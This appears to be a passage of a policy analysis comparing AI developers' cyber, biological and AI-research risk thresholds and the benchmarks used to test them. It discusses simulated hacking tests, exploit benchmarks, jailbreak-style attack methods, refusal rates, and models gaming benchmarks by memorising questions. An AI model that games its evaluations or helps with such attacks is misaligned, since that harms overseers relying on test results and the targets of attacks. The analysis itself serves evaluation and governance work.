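| Cyber: Google DeepMind | Expected harm | None named | A world without generative AI |
| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |
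| Biology: OpenAI, High | Capability | People with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 |
| Biology: Google DeepMind | Expected harm | Low to medium resources | "Additional" harm, as in cyber |
| Biology: Anthropic, known weapons | Capability | People with basic technical training | None stated |
| Biology: Anthropic, novel weapons | Capability | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 |
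| AI research: OpenAI | Capability, or speed of progress | – | Research in 2024 |
| AI research: Google DeepMind | Capability, or speed of progress | – | Historical rate of progress |
| AI research: Anthropic | Capability, or speed of progress | – | Progress without significant help from AI |

Most of the stated baselines are fixed, such as the world of 2021 or a world without generative AI. But if a company uses its rivals' current models as the baseline, its threshold nearly always rises as they release new ones.

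Suppose a novice who tries to make a certain weapon succeeds 1% of the time without AI. Every developer promises not to release a model that raises this chance more than two percentage points above what the best rival model allows. The first developer releases a model that raises it to 3%. The second uses that model as its baseline and releases one that raises the chance to 5%, and the third does the same and reaches 7%. After five releases the chance is 11%, and no developer has broken its promise. If they had all measured from the original 1%, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

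The baseline rarely drifts back down. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation.

Some current thresholds have moving baselines that are easy to miss. Amazon asks what its model adds beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which on a plain reading includes a rival's public chatbot. In several of Meta's scenarios, as Jackson and colleagues record them, the model has to make an attack possible for much less than its black-market price. If other AI systems push that price down, Meta's model has to make the attack cheaper still to meet the threshold. Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's High threshold for cyber as having no baseline, but the threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks, and a company could argue that a rival had already removed them.

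A serious argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that if anyone can download a model that gives certain instructions, a second company that refuses to give them protects few people and turns away legitimate users. Fixed baselines also become harder to use over time. To measure uplift over the tools of 2021, testers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, which will be hard to recruit among young scientists. Eventually every new model may exceed a 2021 baseline by so much that the threshold no longer separates one model from another. That seems tolerable, because the safeguards would stay on.

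A company can also keep a fixed threshold but let its response depend on what rivals do. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to alone. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it has to publish a comparison with competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

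This arrangement can also raise standards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a model past the AI-research threshold has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic says it will match them and delay if it has to. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing how good its competitors' safeguards are, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to judge.

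### The April 2026 hacking tests

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted the same simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

OpenAI's High threshold applied to GPT-5.5. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February, and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. These safeguards have three layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters around the model, and later checks of activity to find and stop abusers.

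Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 had dropped the cyber category, and neither version 3.1 (effective 2 April) nor version 3.2 (effective 29 April) restored it. Anthropic still restricted the model through vetted access and its general limits on hacking-related uses. Jackson and colleagues point out that Anthropic's separate compliance framework did contain risk tiers for cyber offence.

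Anthropic had safeguards in this case despite the missing threshold. But without a threshold, outsiders couldn't say in advance what result would lead Anthropic to act, or accuse it of breaking the policy if it had released the model to everyone. Version 3.1 says that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this provision doesn't require it to.

Ten runs per model are too few to show that Anthropic's model was the more dangerous one. Between them, the models completed 8 of 20 runs. If they were equally capable and the 8 successes fell among the 20 runs by chance, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur about 17% of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher exact test, a standard check for small samples. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference established. With the same success rates and 20 runs per model, the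 figure would have been about 2%.

The results fit a wide range of underlying success rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. The models could be equally good at this attack, or Mythos Preview could be several times better.

Both models completed the whole attack more than once, which is the sort of ability that OpenAI's High threshold describes. Whichever model was better, the two companies had similar evidence about the same danger, but one had a published rule that applied to it and the other decided case by case.

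### Astra and the Critical level

The gap between the two policies widened in the autumn. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control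 of a well-protected operating system.

This is strong evidence of the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. The threshold requires more: exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge that a browser, an operating system and some benchmark results were enough to represent many systems. That judgment was cautious and seems reasonable, but another company could have applied the same threshold, waited for more examples and called its model High.

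Developers can also differ in how sure they need to be that a model has crossed a threshold before they act. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August, when it could not rule out the Critical level. Similarly, Anthropic determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A company with an identically worded threshold could act months later if it waited for proof.

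Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more requests and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anterola and colleagues find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at Anthropic or DeepMind, so neither company could have given one of its own models a comparable rating. Some other developers have more similar thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, Microsoft's Critical level includes helping experts attack hardened targets in new ways, and Meta has a threshold for automatically finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws. But the wording differs, and each company applies its own. The rating alone therefore does not show that Astra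 was the most dangerous model in the industry in September, or that OpenAI had been less careful than its rivals.

Anthropic has since delayed a model over similar concerns. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, which has no cyber threshold, as current.

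Both companies held back a model because of the harm it might do to other people's computers. Their conduct was more alike than their thresholds, and comparing only the published wording would not have shown this. The first half of premise 3 clearly fails for cyber, where one of the three companies has no threshold and the other two have different types of threshold. It comes closest to holding for known biological weapons.

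### A threshold met by expectation

Earlier in November, Anthropic had announced in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had reached a threshold of its own, for automated AI research. In an amendment of 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

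In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, because the card is about one model, whereas the filing is about where the company's research is going, and the policy lets Anthropic act should it "observe or expect" a doubling.

It makes sense to include expectations because benchmark results show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is over, so a company that waited for them would add safeguards late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.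 METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

However, a forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much it expects progress to speed up, or when.

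The determination also isn't evidence that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals in automating research. DeepMind's speed threshold concerns an acceleration that has already happened, and OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger one. If all three companies were moving at the same pace, Anthropic would still be the first to announce that it had met its threshold.

Even within Anthropic's policy, the consequences of crossing this threshold are unclear. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November the company had determined that the threshold was met but had not named any model that had crossed it. Read literally, the policy doesn't require the review on the basis of that determination alone. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

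## Whether evaluations in one category measure the same thing

A threshold has an effect only if someone tests whether a model has reached it. Premise 4 is that evaluations in the same category measure the same thing under the same conditions. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Designers link benchmarks to risk categories in different ways, so two scores in the same category can measure largely unrelated things.

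### How a category becomes a score

AIR-Bench 2024, which Zeng and colleagues built on the AIR 2024 taxonomy, has an unusually clear link to written rules. It works in four steps:

1. Start with the taxonomy's 314 narrowest categories, which come from government documents and company policies.
2. Write requests in each category that a model should refuse.
3. Send the requests to a model and have an AI grader mark each reply, with intermediate marks for replies between refusal and compliance.
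4. Average the marks for each category or for the whole benchmark.

The copy hosted by AIMS, a benchmark site at Stanford, has 7,723 requests, or about 25 per category. If the requests were spread evenly, a model could comply with every request in one category, refuse all the others and still score 99.7% overall. The category scores are therefore much more useful than the total.

AIR-Bench measures how readily a model refuses, not how much damage it could do. A model that agrees to write malware but can't program scores worse than one that programs well but refuses. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so researchers also use tests such as XSTest, which, according to AIMS's *XSTest* page, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

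The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The original paper covered 22 models, and the public leaderboard has since grown to 66. AIMS marks the benchmark as saturated, which generally means that it no longer separates the best models well. Developers also don't seem to report scores on it much. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench* page listed only one result, a score of 0.880 that Microsoft had reported for its own model, MAI-Thinking-1.

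The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) turns the EU AI Act's legal requirements into technical ones and matches each to existing benchmarks. It has 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks, according to *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026). *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none of the 12 models the framework's designers tested fully complied with the Act. That conclusion depends on the designers' interpretation, because the Act doesn't set pass marks for these benchmarks. The designers also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks themselves.

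AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and academics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and suicide. Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts, split between a practice set and a hidden official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. A written standard defines what counts as a bad answer. For example, a chatbot may describe in general terms how a type of weapon works but may not help anyone make one. A group of AI graders applies the standard, and each chatbot gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent.

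The prompts imitate either a naive user or one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They don't imitate an expert attacker, and each conversation ends after one reply. A good grade is therefore evidence that a chatbot handles ordinary misuse well, but only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who keeps trying for a week.

These benchmarks treat cyber risk differently. AIR-Bench checks whether a model refuses to help with attacks, so a high score is reassuring. COMPL-AI tests the security of the model itself. AILuminate puts hacking under nonviolent crimes, together with fraud and drug offences, so a chatbot's grade in that category is not specific to cyber risk. ExploitBench measures the ability to write attacks, so a high score, such as the 100% that OpenAI's Astra achieved, is a cause for concern.

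### What existing benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well widely used benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from five benchmarks that large developers report and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each one tests. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled all the questions. Its labels agreed well with the experts' on the sample, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

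The Code doesn't list which capabilities and tendencies belong to each of its four specified risks, so the researchers decided. Few questions test the central ability behind each risk (see the last column of the table).

| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
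| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because it mostly counts questions about discriminatory bias and hallucination, where a model states falsehoods. A wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination, so an ordinary exam question can count as coverage of manipulation. Only 0.3% of the questions test manipulation directly. The total may also count some questions twice, since one question can have several labels.

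The low figures for CBRN and cyber have a different weakness. If CBRN questions are as rare as the AI labeller found, a random sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the good agreement on the sample is weak evidence that the labeller can recognise a CBRN question. The corpus also appears to include about 100,000 auxiliary training questions that come with the MMLU benchmark but aren't part of the test that developers report.

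The researchers also left some relevant tests out of the corpus, including coding benchmarks and biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which they found OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The study gives good reason to doubt that popular general-purpose benchmarks can show compliance with the Code, but it doesn't show that developers fail to test for severe risks.

### What has to match before two scores are comparable

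Two developers can run the same benchmark and still get scores that outsiders can't compare. At least seven conditions need to match.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | Versions sold under one name can differ in ability and in how often they refuse |
| Tools | A model that can run code or search the web may solve tasks it would otherwise fail |
| Computing budget | More time to reason often leads to better answers |
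| Number of attempts | A model with ten tries has more chances to succeed than a model with one |
| Safeguards | Filters can block answers that the model is able to give |
| Elicitation (effort to draw out an ability) | Better instructions or extra training can reveal abilities that a quick test misses |
| Grader | A lenient grader can pass an answer that a strict one would fail |

Some of this is easy to report. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that academic journals require authors to state the exact model version, how the tested model relates to the best available ones, and whether its reasoning mode was on. This would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

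#### An invented example of a reversed ranking

Suppose two models attempt 100 hacking tasks. Model A always solves the same 40 and never solves the others. Model B has a 20% chance of solving a given task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A solves 40 and B solves about 20, so A appears twice as dangerous.

Now suppose the tester allows ten attempts per task. A still solves 40. The chance that B fails a task ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so B solves about 89. B overtakes A on the third attempt, when B's expected total reaches about 49.

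The realistic number of attempts depends on the risk. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and can try again, so ten attempts may be a fair test. Someone with ten sets of laboratory instructions may not know which one is right, and checking each could take months. A score based on the best of ten answers would then exaggerate how much the model helps.

#### Safeguards and graders

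Safeguards have reversed model rankings in recent tests. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well a model can simulate an environment in text. Most of its 20 models answered nearly every item, but Claude Opus 5 refused 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 41%, almost always because Anthropic's filters detected forbidden cyber content. On the items they answered, Opus 5 scored 44% and Fable 5.1 scored 37%. If refusals count as failures, Fable 5.1 leads with about 22%, compared with about 16% for Opus 5.

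Leaving out the refused items can skew the comparison, because the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average. Opus 5 refused 73% of the items that depended on something more than 40 turns earlier, but 41% of the rest. Fable 5.1 refused 41% of each group, so the two models answered different mixtures of questions.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports an even bigger change. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused a meaningful share of questions, it ranked last of four models by raw score but first when only answered questions counted. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it missed 258 questions, 215 of which the other three models all answered correctly.

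Each way of scoring is useful for a different purpose. A hospital choosing a chatbot should count refusals as failures, because an unanswered question doesn't help a doctor. Someone estimating how dangerous the model would be if it were stolen should test it without the filters. But one company's score with filters on isn't comparable to another's with filters off.

Scores from benchmarks with the same name may also not be comparable if the instructions or graders differ. AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes results from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where testers put 400 harmful requests directly to each model. In the original HarmBench, testers applied 16 attack methods to the requests and used a different grader. A model that refuses a direct request may well comply when one of the attacks is used, so its HELM score can't be compared with an original HarmBench score.

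### Biological risk as the hard case

Developers' thresholds are more alike for biological risk than for any other category, but their test results may still not be comparable. Nobody can safely test the whole harmful task, so each developer chooses which substitutes to use, such as questions about solving laboratory problems.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chosen partly because they published more detail than most companies. The table shows which tests appeared in each report.

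| Test | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose one answer | Choose all correct answers | Choose one answer |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | Written answers | Yes | Yes |
| Other LAB-Bench biology questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | No | No | Yes |
| Long-form biorisk questions; tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Yes | No | No |
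| Long-form virology; bioweapons knowledge; creative biology; short computational tasks | No | Yes | No |

All three developers ran the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA, but in different formats. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers to make it harder and more realistic. That probably made it a better measure of danger, but it also made OpenAI's score harder to compare with the other developers' scores.

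A test's answer format can hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose one answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later required both models to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may no longer have been able to distinguish the two models. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may partly explain why the results differed.

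A score also needs something to compare it with. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. The virology comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had to choose all the correct answers and Gemini had to choose only one.

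If a model does worse than experts on an easy test, that is some evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Once it outscores them, the test no longer provides that evidence, although a high score doesn't prove the model could help make a weapon. Gemini had already outscored experts on half of its tests in 2025. Much stronger models exist now, so these tests are presumably even less useful for ruling out danger.

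Newer tests leave more room for improvement. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests how well models reason about and modify real laboratory procedures. Of the nine models tested at their highest reasoning settings, the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 59%. These results are a much better basis for comparison than three companies' separate reports, because one team chose the questions and settings for all nine models. But the test scores refusals and badly formatted answers as zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7% of the requests, and GLM 5.2 gave badly formatted answers to 12%, so their scores partly reflect problems other than poor knowledge of biology.

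#### Studies of human uplift

A benchmark tests only the model, while an uplift study tests whether the model helps people, usually by comparing the work of participants who have access to it with the work of those who don't. Uplift studies measure something closer to what developers worry about, but they are even harder to standardise. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that studies differ in who counts as a non-expert, which threats they include, what participants may use without the model, how experts score the plans, and how much improvement counts as uplift.

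The team, which includes Amazon researchers, proposes setting all of these in advance. In its study, experts graded attack plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The researchers tested whether the model helped people create a plan and, separately, whether it helped them improve one they had already made. The model sometimes gave expert-level instructions in all four CBRN areas, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

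Even a study this careful is difficult to compare with other companies' thresholds. For the biology part, the researchers excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree, so the study could miss a model that helps the science graduates in Anthropic's threshold but not beginners. Participants without the model could search the internet, which differs from OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. The study also required a statistically significant difference, which a small study can fail to find even when the model helps.

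### What developers report about their tests

Outsiders could partly correct for such differences if developers described their tests fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these descriptions, with 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat a test relates to, the test's design and grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what its performance was compared with, and how the developer interpreted the result. Reports get full, half or no credit on each criterion.

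STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Developers can leave out dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body and publish its statement.

None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined met all the criteria. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as separate rules for human and AI graders, which leaves 23. Sixteen of these were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The missing items included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

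Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest. OpenAI met at least part of 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. The developers also left out different information. On the virology test, Google reported how uncertain its score was but left out the human experts' results, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

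Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. As a sensible precaution, they had two people independently assess most of the tests and gave the developers a chance to object. The reports came out before the standard did, so their gaps don't break any commitment to follow it. Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time, and they recommend repeating the exercise on newer models.

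Broader evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which include safety tests, remain sparse. *Evaluation Cards* relies on a growing community collection of results, so a company's result may be missing because the company didn't publish it or because nobody has added it yet.

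Premise 4 therefore fails for the easiest comparison, which is between the results companies publish about their own models. It can hold when one outside team gives every model the same test under the same conditions, but that test may measure only a small part of the category.

### Whether shared tests would stay useful

One objection to a shared test is that developers would train their models to pass it. Even without cheating, they could raise their scores by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the test. Test questions also leak into training data. Prandi and colleagues cite research which found that many leading models showed signs of having memorised questions from two mathematics benchmarks. On a refusal test, a model might learn to recognise the usual wording of dangerous requests but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

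Fixed tests also go out of date. Buscemi and colleagues criticise COMPL-AI for using a fixed set of benchmarks that covers only language models. They are building software for the supervised test environments that every EU country must set up by August 2027. Medical and credit-scoring systems need different tests, so the software lets testers choose suitable ones and stores all the results in a common format. This should help officials find and reuse evidence, but storing scores from different tests together doesn't make them comparable.

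A shared core of questions, along with private and changing tests, would deal with much of this. AILuminate already has some of these features. Its practice and official sets are random draws from the same pool, so a chatbot that does much better on the practice set has probably learned the practice questions. MLCommons publishes only 10% of the practice set, keeps the official set confidential and has reserve prompts to add later. It also keeps its AI graders secret, because a developer that knew them could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe.

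This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the graders. Hidden questions can also leak if a developer records what testers send to its servers. Changing the questions makes it harder to track progress over time, but testers can adjust for this by giving some older models both the old and new sets. If those models score five points lower on the new questions, a newer model that scores the same on them as last year's model did on the old ones has probably improved.

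Developers would still need their own tests for new abilities. When OpenAI needed fresh hacking tasks for Astra, waiting for agreement on a new shared test would have taken too long. But private tests only help outsiders compare companies if someone can run them on more than one company's models. Anthropic's test of bioweapons knowledge for Claude Opus 4 had 33 private questions, and Anthropic's report included no example questions.

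## Putting different thresholds on one scale

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm to expect. Premise 3 could still hold despite this difference if readers could convert one threshold into the other, as they convert miles into kilometres. Anterola and colleagues tried to make such conversions in July 2026. They translated the cyber thresholds into dollars of harm per year, concluded that nobody can yet do the equivalent for biological weapons, and compared the thresholds for AI research by the speed of progress.

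### Expected harm as a common unit

The unit comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, in which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse. The estimates should help a company decide where to set its capability thresholds, without settling each release by themselves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a procedure in *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling*:

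1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Model how the harm would come about.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much a model could change that.
5. Estimate what a particular model adds.
6. Combine the estimates across scenarios.

Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from each type of attack as follows:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

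For each type of attack, the method subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with AI, then adds up the differences. The total applies to a model that anyone can use through a public service. For other release conditions, the method multiplies the total by a factor. The factor is 2 for open weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and far below 1 for access limited to vetted customers.

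One example is phishing, where criminals trick people into handing over passwords. The risk model assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. An AI system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of those would succeed. The added harm would be $19.2 billion.

This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the new attempts. If the original 80 million attempts also began to succeed 12% of the time, phishing alone would add another $16 billion. The general formula allows for that, but the worked example leaves it out.

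### The cyber estimate

Under public access, the added harm across ten types of attack comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in SB 53. To bring the harm down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what they would have with a public model.

The table shows the estimates for each release condition, and how they change with the assumed cost of cybercrime without AI.

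| Release condition | Cybercrime at $100 billion | At $500 billion (central) | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
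| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the baseline at $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other figures scale with this baseline. At the low end, a developer could leave attackers with 7.4% of public access and stay below $1 billion. At the high end, the limit is 0.74%. A developer whose safeguards left 3% would be within the limit at the low end but at about four times the limit at the high end.

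Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the values for the ten types of attack so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the release factors. These assumptions can greatly affect comparisons between developers. If two companies have equally capable models, but one offers its model publicly with filters and the other serves only vetted customers, the method puts the first company's expected harm about 120 times higher, entirely because of factors that nobody has measured.

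Measuring them would take data on how often false identities pass a customer check, how often tricks get past a model's refusals, and how well the developer protects its model weights from theft. The published figures, such as Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's tests, cover only a small part of this. Even if real attackers did no better than the testers and never tried twice, that rate would leave them with 8.5% of their access, nearly six times the 1.5% target.

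#### What the estimate barely measures

Test results have surprisingly little effect on the total. The estimate uses one capability test, the simulated corporate attack from April 2026. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, which gives a total of $67.9 billion. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, which gives $55.9 billion. A model that never completed it would still have a total of $49.9 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the Mythos Preview total comes from phishing, commodity malware and similar crimes that the test doesn't cover.

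So the finding that public access exceeds $1 billion is robust, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous models from safer ones, since it holds even for a model that failed every run. A comparison between two developers would also consist mostly of amounts that are the same for both.

The test result may be a poor guide to real attacks. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated success rates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4% rather than 60%. They present the gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the total would still be above $50 billion.

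The model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. This is a large omission, because software companies use the same AI models to find and fix flaws, and email providers can filter phishing at enormous scale. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half the added harm from the low-skill crimes, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it. Anterola and colleagues therefore think their conclusion about public access still holds, unless defensive AI also works well against skilled intruders.

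The comparison with SB 53 is a harder problem, because the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from crimes that cost thousands of dollars each, while SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident. Only two of the ten types of attack have an average cost above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country. With the model's inputs, public access to Mythos Preview would add about one successful attack of either kind every 380 years, and an average of roughly $10 million a year in harm. Some attacks on software suppliers, which average $500 million, might also exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues say they use the legal figure only for scale, but it would still be misleading for a company to describe a yearly total as "below the SB 53 benchmark".

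Jackson and colleagues propose producing such estimates with Bayesian networks instead, which are diagrams of how one factor affects another. Each link has a probability, which analysts update as evidence arrives. They demonstrate the approach on phishing. A network could show that stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up the types of attack as though they were separate. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and two companies that choose their own could get very different answers from the same diagram.

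Cyber thresholds can be converted to one scale arithmetically, but the result reflects the assumptions more than the developers. The method is more useful for identifying what to measure next than for comparing developers. It also makes the release condition part of the threshold, whereas a capability threshold can easily leave it out.

### A cyber floor of at least one completion

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor under which every developer would strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack from start to finish. The floor isn't based on the dollar estimate. The number of runs, the software around the model and the computing budget would be fixed in advance. At the time, no model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April, the floor would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold.

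In statistical terms, they apply the floor when the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on the completion rate exceeds zero. A Clopper–Pearson interval is the range of success rates that fit the observed results. For a 95% interval, the lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time.

The rule was meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the outcome, but it only requires at least one completion. One completion in ten runs gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.0025, which is above zero. One completion in a thousand runs would also give a bound above zero, and no completions always gives exactly zero.

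That is a sensible tripwire because a single genuine completion proves that the model can do the task. False alarms are therefore not much of a concern, and the bigger risk is missing a capable model. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, ten runs have an 18% chance of including a success, while a hundred runs have an 87% chance. A developer that could choose the number of runs would have good reason to choose a small number.

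Requiring the bound to exceed 5% would give real protection against a lucky run. A model would then need at least three completions in ten, so the floor would have applied to Mythos Preview but not to GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any other figure would need defending. Their choice gives up some statistical caution, but it seems right for a minimum.

The computing budget, set at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), matters at least as much. In earlier research on the same simulated attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten runs at the fixed budget might therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

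Developers probably now differ at the proposal's two higher levels, which are for finding flaws without human help and for breaking into well-protected targets. The strongest models have improved so much since April that most would presumably reach the lowest level. That level would still require safeguards from all of their developers, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the developers apart.

### Why there is no biological floor

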